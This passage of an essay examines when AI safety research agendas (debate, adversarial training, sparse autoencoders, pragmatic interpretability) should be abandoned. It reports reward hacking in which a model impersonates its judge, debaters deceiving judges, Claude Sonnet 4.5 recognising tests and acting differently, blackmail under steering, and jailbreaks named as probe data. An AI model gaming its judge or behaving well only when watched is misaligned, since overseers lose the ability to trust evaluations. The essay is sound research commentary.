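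Guan and Hou call the failure structural and say the scale of their experiment did not cause it, but their evidence does not really support that. They mostly used a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and their larger models had only three and eight billion. They kept the debates shallow to save computing power and did not measure obfuscation. They concede that these limits probably contributed to the result. The implementation is therefore the most likely cause of the failure, and the result is hardly evidence against the core idea.

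A Google DeepMind team got a better result with a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model critiqued the solution before the judge decided. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

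Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. For example, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

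The gain of two percentage points is modest. The stability matters more, because on a task with no answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

The result depends on limiting the critic to at most 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a summary of the work that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and described flaws as catastrophic and irrefutable. A limit that prevents such tactics may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

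Other recent results are also mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions became more accurate while the critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues its case to the judge. They found debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

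None of this shows that the obfuscated arguments problem has gone away. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the critic responds once to a complete solution and the first debater replies at most once, so there is no long tree of subclaims in which to hide a flaw. Mathematics is also close to the area where the OpenAI team already expected debate to work. The goal has narrowed too. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything a model knows, whereas Brown-Cohen and Kenton want an accurate reward during training and discard the critic afterward. They accept the critic lying as long as the first debater's solutions improve.

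Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers. They plan to continue but name no result or date that would change their minds. On the last three of the five questions, debate's advance criteria are therefore weaker in 2026 than in 2019, when the OpenAI team at least had a threshold.

### Redwood's injury classifier

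In 2021 Redwood Research tried to stop a language model trained on fan fiction from ever describing anyone getting injured, without making its writing worse. Injuries stood in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. Redwood used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail and researchers then train the system on those failures. The approach depended on the assumption that this would also remove failures nobody had found yet.

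In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, team member dmz (2022) recalled that the original aim was a system that never produced an injurious completion, as far as the team could tell. The team thought this would have been the first time a deep learning system had avoided a hard-to-define catastrophe so reliably.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tested a classifier that filters the completions suggested by a separate text generator. Before adversarial training, the classifier with a very strict threshold cut the share of injurious completions from 2.4% to about 0.003%, which was close to the smallest rate the team could measure. Adversarial training made little difference to that figure.

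Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Contractors trying to get text describing an injury past the classifier needed 44 minutes on average, up from 20 before the training. With a software tool that suggested changes to the text, they needed 26 minutes, up from 13. But the aim was a system that never fails, and attackers without the tool still succeeded in under an hour on average.

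In its first, more optimistic account of the results, in May 2022, the team said that contractors with the tool could find a failure every 13 minutes for about $8, roughly 1,000 times cheaper than finding one by sampling text at random. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do much better than random sampling. The team then timed contractors without the tool, which is where the 20-minute figure comes from, and found that the tool made them less than twice as fast.

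In September the team also corrected its overall assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which says that the work fell well short of its target. Random sampling still turned up failures, and some of the remaining failures were egregious. The team added a note to its first account saying its tone had been too positive for such weak results. It also declined to call the project a proper negative result, because its own training choices might have caused the failure.

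Redwood's aim provides reasonably good answers to the first three questions. The assumption was clear, an injurious completion would count against it, and the threshold was zero. But a threshold for complete success is a poor criterion for dropping an agenda, because a project that misses it could be anywhere from nearly successful to hopeless. The aim, as the team later restated it, had no date. It included plans for what to do after success, such as removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, but no plan for failure.

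The decision came afterwards. The team had a list of improvements, including redefining the task and training the generator itself instead of filtering its output. But these would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team expected to learn faster in simpler settings. Redwood later moved to other approaches to AI safety.

### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised truth-finding tries to identify what a model represents as true without relying on human labels or the model's outputs. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It rests on the assumption that a feature with this consistency represents truth.

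In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that arbitrary features other than truth can also have the consistency structure that contrast-consistent search looks for. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each text, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the truth. They proposed checks of this kind for future methods, so anyone who tries again has a test stated in advance.

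### Why one failure led to repair and the other to departure

Debate had the more damaging result, but research on it continued. Barnes and Christiano could say exactly which assumption had failed, which was that an honest debater with limited computing power can find the flaw in an opponent's argument. That gave theorists a precise problem, and Irving had the skills and motivation to work on it.

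Redwood's result was much harder to interpret. The definition of an injury, the training data, the choice of a filter and adversarial training itself were all possible causes, which is the Duhem-Quine problem in practice. Any one repair might have fixed the wrong thing. Redwood could reasonably drop the work without believing that adversarial training was a dead end, as long as it believed its researchers would learn more elsewhere. Because the cause is unclear, a critic cannot use the project as strong evidence against adversarial training.

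Work to repair debate has been slow. Almost six years after Barnes and Christiano described the problem, neither Guan and Hou nor Kenton and colleagues have measured whether a trained debater can still win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. That pace may be reasonable for a hard problem. But neither the OpenAI team nor its successors have set a deadline or a limit on repairs, so they have no agreed point for deciding that the work has taken too long.

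## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a decision about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) much faster than researchers have about debate. In April 2024 it listed scaling up SAEs as one of its two main goals, and in March 2025 it announced that it was cutting back this work.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, and changes that list layer by layer. Each number rarely has a single meaning, and the same one might be high for baseball, legal citations and Korean text. Researchers usually explain this by superposition, the idea that a model represents many more concepts than the list has numbers. In this account, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many of the numbers. The directions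 overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

An SAE is an attempt to separate the overlapping directions again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form, which is slightly simplified here. If x is the list of activations, the two halves are:

encoder: z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

decoder: x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The encoder turns x into a sparse code, z, which is a much longer list with one entry for each direction in the dictionary. Researchers call these entries latents. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it reaches a learned threshold, so nearly all of them are zero. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its entry in z and adds up the results, which gives x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. The dictionary directions are the rows of W₂, and training sets them along with the other weights and offsets.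 It does so by minimising a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero latents, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Suppose the activations are (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activations perfectly as 3.1 × A + 3.9 × B. It could also use 5 × C, which gives (3, 4) and a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the perfect version has a loss of 0.2 because it uses two directions, and the approximate version has a loss of 0.12. Training therefore favours C, even though it loses a little information.

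Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should learn. They label the latents after training, usually by asking a language model what the texts that activate a latent most strongly have in common. Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries ranging from about 16,000 to about a million directions. In one SAE with 131,000 directions, about 114 latents are active on an average token.

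Researchers hoped the directions would be the concepts the model itself uses. Auditors could then see which concepts were active when a model gave an answer, including concepts they had not thought to look for. Some researchers saw this as a route to "enumerative safety", which would need a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. But the loss rewards only short, accurate descriptions. In the example, training favours C whether or not the model uses C as a concept, and nobody has a list of a real model's concepts to check the dictionary against.

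### The team's goals in April 2024

Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described the aim of breaking activations down into interpretable parts that captured the model's "true ontology", the set of concepts it really uses. Google DeepMind's summary of the update named two main goals, scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs.

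The team wrote that it did not know how useful this research would be for safety, and that mechanistic interpretability was not yet very useful for practical tasks. Partly for that reason, it tried using SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, adding a single latent for anger produced angry text more reliably than the existing steering method did, for the same damage to the model's general performance. This excited the team because it suggested that SAEs were finding more than clusters in the data. When the team tried steering toward weddings using only the latents it could interpret, the results were much worse than with the existing method.

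Google DeepMind also lacked a reliable way to judge the quality of an SAE. It could measure reconstruction error and sparsity, but it called such measures highly imperfect proxies. It could ask a language model to label the latents and then score the labels, but it worried that this might favour simple latents that respond to one word over the subtler ones it cared about.

The team doesn't name a result that would lead it to stop, either in the summary or in the update's sections on SAEs. It did drop one smaller project, which was to test SAEs on Tracr models. Researchers build these small networks from a known program, so they know the true concepts in advance. To create superposition, the team had to compress the models, and it found that compression tended to change the program the models ran. It gave up on compression and published the reasons to save others the effort. This was a sensible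 decision, though the team had not said beforehand how much difficulty would make it stop.

### Detecting harmful requests

By early 2025 the team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a practical task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might do better than simpler methods.

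The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it came with a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training), whether or not the jailbreak worked. The team also included harmful-looking requests that it had made harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

A detector is most useful if it works on attacks its makers have not seen. The team therefore kept some datasets, jailbreaks and harmless rewrites out of training and used them for an out-of-distribution test (a test on data unlike the training data).

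| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the requests | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of prompts that look toxic and that models often wrongly refuse, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a computer-generated suffix | The "evil confidant" prompt and one by a jailbreaker known as Pliny |
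| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; find synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

Where it had a choice, the team put the weaker jailbreaks in the training set to make the final test harder.

The team then trained two kinds of detector on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a linear probe, which can use every number in the activations. The other was a k-sparse probe, which can use only k of the SAE's latents. The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data, since people had labelled that data for this purpose. But it predicted that sparse probes would generalise better to new data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer coincidences from the training set.

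The team measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe got 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar data, and with about 20 the probes could fit the training set. But they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

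### Repairing the tool and cleaning the data

The team first suspected that its Gemma Scope SAEs had missed concepts that matter only in conversations, because it had trained them on ordinary text. It therefore used chat data both to train new SAEs from scratch and to fine-tune the old ones. Both methods helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The best single latent from the fine-tuned SAEs came close to the probe in some cases. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning, or adding the probe's training prompts to the data, made no clear difference.

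Another check showed that the SAEs caused part of the problem. The team trained linear probes on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction, instead of on the original activations. These probes scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar data, but out of distribution they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent in the original activations.

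Smith and colleagues still could not say how much of the failure this explained. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. The SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or some latents might have represented coincidental patterns in the data, which a probe limited to a few latents could still use. If the SAEs were just imperfect, better training could fix them, but if they could not isolate a concept that people need, the problem might be fundamental. By the end, the team was less confident that even an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe on this task.

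The SAEs helped the team find mistakes in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could have scored well by spotting punctuation. The team removed this and several other formatting differences before running the final test.

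Cleaning the data probably helped the linear probe too, which might otherwise have learned the same coincidences and done worse on new data. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed. The team thought it might eventually have found the problem without SAEs, but probably not with linear probes alone.

The experiment also could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, even if they had one, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and a sparse probe could have beaten it by at most 0.001. It could still show whether SAEs came close to the baseline, which the team had said would be encouraging as long as the SAE was doing something different from the baseline.

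### Three other negative results

The team called its results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". It also relied on three studies that had tested SAEs on other tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether a practitioner with five standard methods would do better with SAE probes as an extra option. They used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline appeared on the front page, and assumed that the practitioner always picks the method that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly.

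The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favour SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the training labels, or tested the probes on a different kind of text. SAE probes gave no meaningful average advantage under any of these conditions. One latent that responded to mentions of living rooms generalised poorly across languages, scoring 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations.

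The study also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A team at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use the whole text but kept the baseline on the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baseline could use the whole text as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers described their results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

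Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to strip two small Gemma models of biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Their test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for the first model. They then looked for latents that were active on hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia text, and set each one to a fixed negative value whenever it became active.

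Sometimes this worked well. When Farrell and colleagues set a latent for evolution and natural selection to about −20, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about bats and antibiotic resistance, with hardly any effect on other text. Setting the latent to zero had no effect. To remove more knowledge, they had to change many latents at once. Compared with the SAE method, an established method that retrains part of the model caused a similar amount of forgetting and did less damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but more damage to its predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve a great deal.

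The third study, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detecting and steering. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For steering, another model graded the outputs from 0 to 2, with high marks only for fluent text that followed the instruction and included the concept. These are some of their average scores:

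| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The last two rows weaken the case against SAEs as detectors. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the SAE nearly matched the other methods at detection. Many of the latents' automatic labels were evidently poor, which is a separate problem from a poor dictionary. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where prompting did far better than every other method in the table. The linear probe was worse than SAEs at steering, although it had easily beaten them at detecting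 harmful requests.

More than a year after Google DeepMind's decision, Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the steering result. They chose latents by matching them to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength of each latent separately. Some sets of latents then steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and had scored 0.615 in the original study, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen used different and often simpler concepts, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the original result was probably partly due to poor labels. Researchers have also continued working on unlearning, in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

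### How the evidence led to the decision

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave three reasons for the decision in an exchange on X. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed. Researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, such as missing concepts and "absorption", in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. The few successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

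The third reason depends more on judgement than the other two. In one success, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and the SAEs did better than the baselines. Smith and colleagues discounted this result because a concept that simple is probably easy for an SAE to capture. They may well be right, but the team had not said in advance which tasks would count. Someone who wanted to continue could have discounted harmful intent as too vague a concept, which is one of the explanations the team itself considered.

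The four negative results were also not fully independent. All four studies used Gemma Scope for at least some of their main results, so a single fault in it could have affected every test, as with the activation-reading tool. Two studies reduced this risk: Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with another group's SAEs on a Llama model, and Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAEs for one of their two models.

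The studies also shared researchers. The team described the other studies as parallel external work, but two of its members, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, co-wrote the study with 113 datasets, and a third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the unlearning study. The same few people therefore chose many of the tasks. This doesn't make the results wrong, and researchers who have invested heavily in a method have little reason to exaggerate its failures. Only the Stanford team behind *AxBench* was separate, and it thanked Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents.

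Failures on probing, unlearning and steering are still stronger evidence than four failures on probing alone would have been. The original case for a large investment was that SAEs would transform most of what interpretability researchers wanted to do. A method that good should have clearly won on at least one of these tasks, even if the tests were imperfect. The failures are much weaker evidence against the modest claim that SAEs are sometimes useful, which the team did not reject.

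The team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, meaning work on understanding and improving them. It suggested that the field as a whole had probably invested too much in them. It kept SAEs for exploratory work, such as finding out why a model fails unexpectedly. It shifted its effort to comparing models before and after training, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. The team also released some unfinished work, including a new training penalty that removes latents active on a large share of tokens. One member said they would probably have checked it more carefully if they had been continuing with SAEs.

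The team said it could imagine returning to SAEs if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on their core problems. Matryoshka SAEs were already an encouraging example, since a fairly small change to the loss had substantially reduced absorption. But the team did not say how much progress would be enough, or on which measure. The harmful-intent test could presumably be that measure, since the team had pointed out that even if SAEs failed the test, it could be used to measure future SAEs. However, the team did not say that its return would depend on the test score.

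### Objections to the test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had chosen the wrong task. Even if an SAE had perfectly separated a model's activations into concepts that people understand, he argued, a sparse probe might generalise no better than a linear one, because a detector that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. In his view, the experiment had tested whether such detectors do work better, which is not really a question about SAEs. He was glad that the team had run it, but he saw the results more as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general.

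Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the labels of the latents and decides which ones a detector may use. His example is a program that guesses people's professions from their biographies. If nearly all the nurses in the training data are women and nearly all the professors are men, the program may learn to guess from gender. With an SAE, a researcher can find the latents for gender and remove them, without needing any examples of male nurses or female professors. Few other methods can do that. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had also done well, which made the example less impressive than he had first thought.

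Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could have been much better and asked for suggestions. He defended the experiment on the grounds that people need to detect harmful intent in practice, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs cannot. He would have been happy with a result slightly worse than the baseline. He took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model does not use harmful intent as a concept or because the SAEs were bad. He added that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

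Marks makes the stronger argument about what the experiment tested, and the team had partly conceded the point when it wrote that it no longer knew whether an ideal SAE should win. Nanda's reply is stronger as a defence of the decision. A team that has to allocate people needs to know whether more work on a method is likely to produce useful results. A bad dictionary or a bad theory of how detectors generalise would each make that less likely, so the team doesn't need to know which one caused the failure.

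Marks and the team also disagreed about what interpretability is for. He attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the rest would come from cases where researchers know what they are worried about but cannot collect clean examples of it. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Someone in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers made a serious effort to create the data.

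A commenter on the team's post raised a different objection, that the comparison was unfair to an unsupervised method. People had defined harmful intent and labelled thousands of examples of it, and a linear probe is built to find the direction that best matches such labels. An SAE has no access to the labels. It also loses information in the reconstruction, so a probe on its latents starts at a disadvantage. The SAE may have found a concept that the model actually uses and that is close but not identical to harmful intent. That concept would be more interesting for understanding the model.

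The team had anticipated part of this objection. It had expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data for that reason, and it had based its prediction on new data, where having labels is less of an advantage. The rest of the objection still applies, because people had defined harmful intent in the new data too. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. That would remove the dependence on human definitions, but a linear probe trained on past refusals would still be the obvious baseline and might do better again.

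In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) later used a similar distinction in a general defence of SAEs. They argue that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. This fits the Google DeepMind experiment well, since the SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful intent but revealed a flaw in the data that nobody had been looking for. It is less clear that SAEs are the best tool even for discovery, because Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in their own datasets, then found that an ordinary linear probe could have revealed them too.

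### A prediction without a threshold for quitting

Google DeepMind's team does well on the first of the five questions and progressively worse on the others. It wrote down its main assumption, that SAEs which will matter later should already help with a practical task. It also predicted that sparse probes would generalise better than linear ones. The public record of both dates from March 2025, when the results were already known, so readers have to trust the team's account of what it had expected. They have good reason to trust it, because the results contradicted the prediction, and a team misreporting its expectations would more likely have claimed to have expected the failure.

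The team also said that failing to come close to a good baseline would count against SAEs, but it did not specify how close they had to come or set a date. The best single latent from the fine-tuned SAEs came close in some cases, and without a number, a supporter of SAEs could have called that a success.

On the fifth question, the team had said it would conclude from a success that SAEs were worth refining further. For a failure, it had said only that the task could be used to measure later SAEs, which sounds more like a plan to continue than a plan to stop. The team had made a prediction in advance but had not set a criterion for abandoning the work, so when the prediction failed, it still had to decide what to do.

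Smith and colleagues wrote that they found it difficult to know how far any single success or failure should change their minds, since one task might suit SAEs badly and another unusually well. This is a fair reason not to decide an agenda's future on one experiment, and also a reason to choose several tasks at the start. In late 2024, for example, the team could have listed four tasks with a baseline for each, and said that it would move most of its people to other work if SAEs came close to the baseline on fewer than two of them by March. Judging by the published results, it would probably have made the same decision, without any need to argue afterwards about whether regular expressions should count.

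## Google DeepMind's wider change of approach and its critics

In December 2025, eight months after it cut back its work on SAEs, the same Google DeepMind team gave up the larger goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Reaching that goal would mean working out from a network's internals how it produces everything it does, which would let someone say for certain whether a model was deceiving its users. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team replaced this goal with "pragmatic interpretability". It would choose problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) turns out well, and measure its progress with objective tasks on today's models.

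### Why the team gave up complete reverse-engineering

Google DeepMind gave three main reasons for the change. Models had become capable enough to show the behaviour that safety researchers worry about, such as recognising a test and acting differently. Ambitious interpretability work, by the team and others, had made disappointing progress. And most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length, use software tools and act over many steps. Such a model picks each word partly at random and also runs programs and reads their results, so explaining how it chose one word covers very little of what it did.

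Some of the obstacles were older. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part was doing. SAEs still left a significant reconstruction error, and larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed.

The team did not rule out reaching the ambitious goal with more time and money, but argued that an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere. It named no single result as decisive, and wrote that the strongest argument for the new approach was now that it seemed to have an impact. Neel Nanda had said much of this months earlier in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In it, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out".

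The team does unusually well on the first of the five questions, because it discussed under a separate heading which of its beliefs the new approach depended on. It wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and it thought AGI was likely enough to arrive in two to five years to favour work that would help by then. It also believed that research with quick feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away. It thought either belief was enough to justify some of the new approach. It conceded that someone who expects AGI to be very different from today's language models should be less enthusiastic about the approach.

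The team concluded that it had measured the wrong things in its SAE research. For much of 2024 it had compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active latents. Nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what an auditor could do with an SAE whose error was slightly smaller. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned far more once it tried SAEs on proxy tasks, such as the harmful-intent experiment, and doubted that it could have confidently decided to cut back without those tasks.

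### The two-week rule

The team calls its real goal a North Star, and a proxy task is an objective task on today's models that should indicate progress towards that goal. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a suitable proxy task is to find a current model that does so and suppress the effect. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success would actually convince you that you were closer to the goal.

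In projects that start from curiosity, researchers instead choose a promising setting first and explore it freely until a preset time limit, ideally two weeks. Google DeepMind aims to drop a direction that shows no promise by then. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should stop or use the one extension allowed. The evidence also has to be meaningful to people who don't work on interpretability. By that standard, a latent that appears to represent awareness of a test is weaker evidence than a vector that makes a model blackmail someone more often.

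These are real criteria for abandoning a project, with a date, a required observation and a consequence. Their weak point is that researchers may choose the proxy task after seeing their results, and someone who has explored for two weeks can usually find some task on which the findings look good. The team also softened the rule in an appendix, where it described the limit as a point to check in and decide consciously whether to continue. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new network architectures, can have a longer limit.

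The rule probably would not have stopped the SAE work in early 2024. By April, the team had steered GPT-2 XL towards anger with a single latent. That is an objective effect on a model's behaviour, so it could have served as the confirming task. The team might now discount a result from such an old model, but the rule alone would not have required it to.

The rule does not apply to the agenda as a whole. The team explicitly allows researchers to pick a hard problem, try one approach for two weeks, and then try another on the same problem. A group could follow this advice and still spend five years testing a new kind of SAE every two weeks. The team comes closest to a higher-level rule when it suggests that people who have nothing to show after several rounds of exploration should consider switching to projects that begin with a proxy task. It does not state what would make it abandon pragmatic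 interpretability. It could have promised, for example, to reconsider after a year if methods that use a model's internals had beaten simpler ones on fewer than three of ten problems chosen in advance.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the test it recognised

The team's main example comes from the alignment tests Anthropic ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

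A five-person team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then tried to stop the model from noticing that it was being tested. The team took the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and subtracted its activations on one such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference, v, is a direction that roughly represents awareness of a test. While the model took the alignment tests, the researchers subtracted αv from its activations, where α sets the strength of the change. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

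Google DeepMind drew several lessons from this. A very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to steer it. The best method used a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, although the team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. Better test data, the usual remedy, would have been hard to produce because the model could detect text that another model had written.

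The 8% is the rate for an altered model in artificial scenarios, not for real users. The team also considered whether v contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it would have caused the problem instead of exposing it, but didn't think this had happened. A separate study that used another method makes the team's view more plausible. According to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers removed a model's written reasoning about being in a test, and its covert misbehaviour increased.

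This case fits the Google DeepMind team's rules less well. Lindsey's group first wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and then noticed more blackmail. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing any blackmail, so the group had to keep experimenting. Aiming for a higher misalignment rate would have ruined the experiment, because the researchers could then have picked whichever vector raised it most. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

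In another project under Lindsey, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a model's "Assistant" character is, with no clear goal, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended that project after four weeks. The Google DeepMind team thought looser rules could work for Lindsey's group because it had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where almost any exploration is likely to find something.

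### Ngo on breakthroughs that nobody can plan

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, was the critic who invoked Newton and Darwin. He objected to the whole style of argument, with its theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year horizon. Ngo suggested that if Newton had considered only plans he expected to work within ten years, the resulting sense of scarcity would have made the discovery less likely.

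Ngo's larger worry was that newer researchers might never learn that anyone had tried to reach a fundamental understanding of intelligence, whereas older researchers who had given up on it at least knew what they had given up on.

He later sorted safety work into three kinds: work mainly useful for persuading politicians and company leaders, engineering that makes models somewhat more aligned, and science that could explain something basic about intelligence. Ambitious interpretability was meant to be science, while the pragmatic version is meant to be engineering, and he feared that much of the pragmatic work would end up as persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested could become a way to produce alarming evidence for officials.

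Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from modest, practical improvements. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. He also pointed out that what Ngo calls "engineering" includes much of what most people call science.

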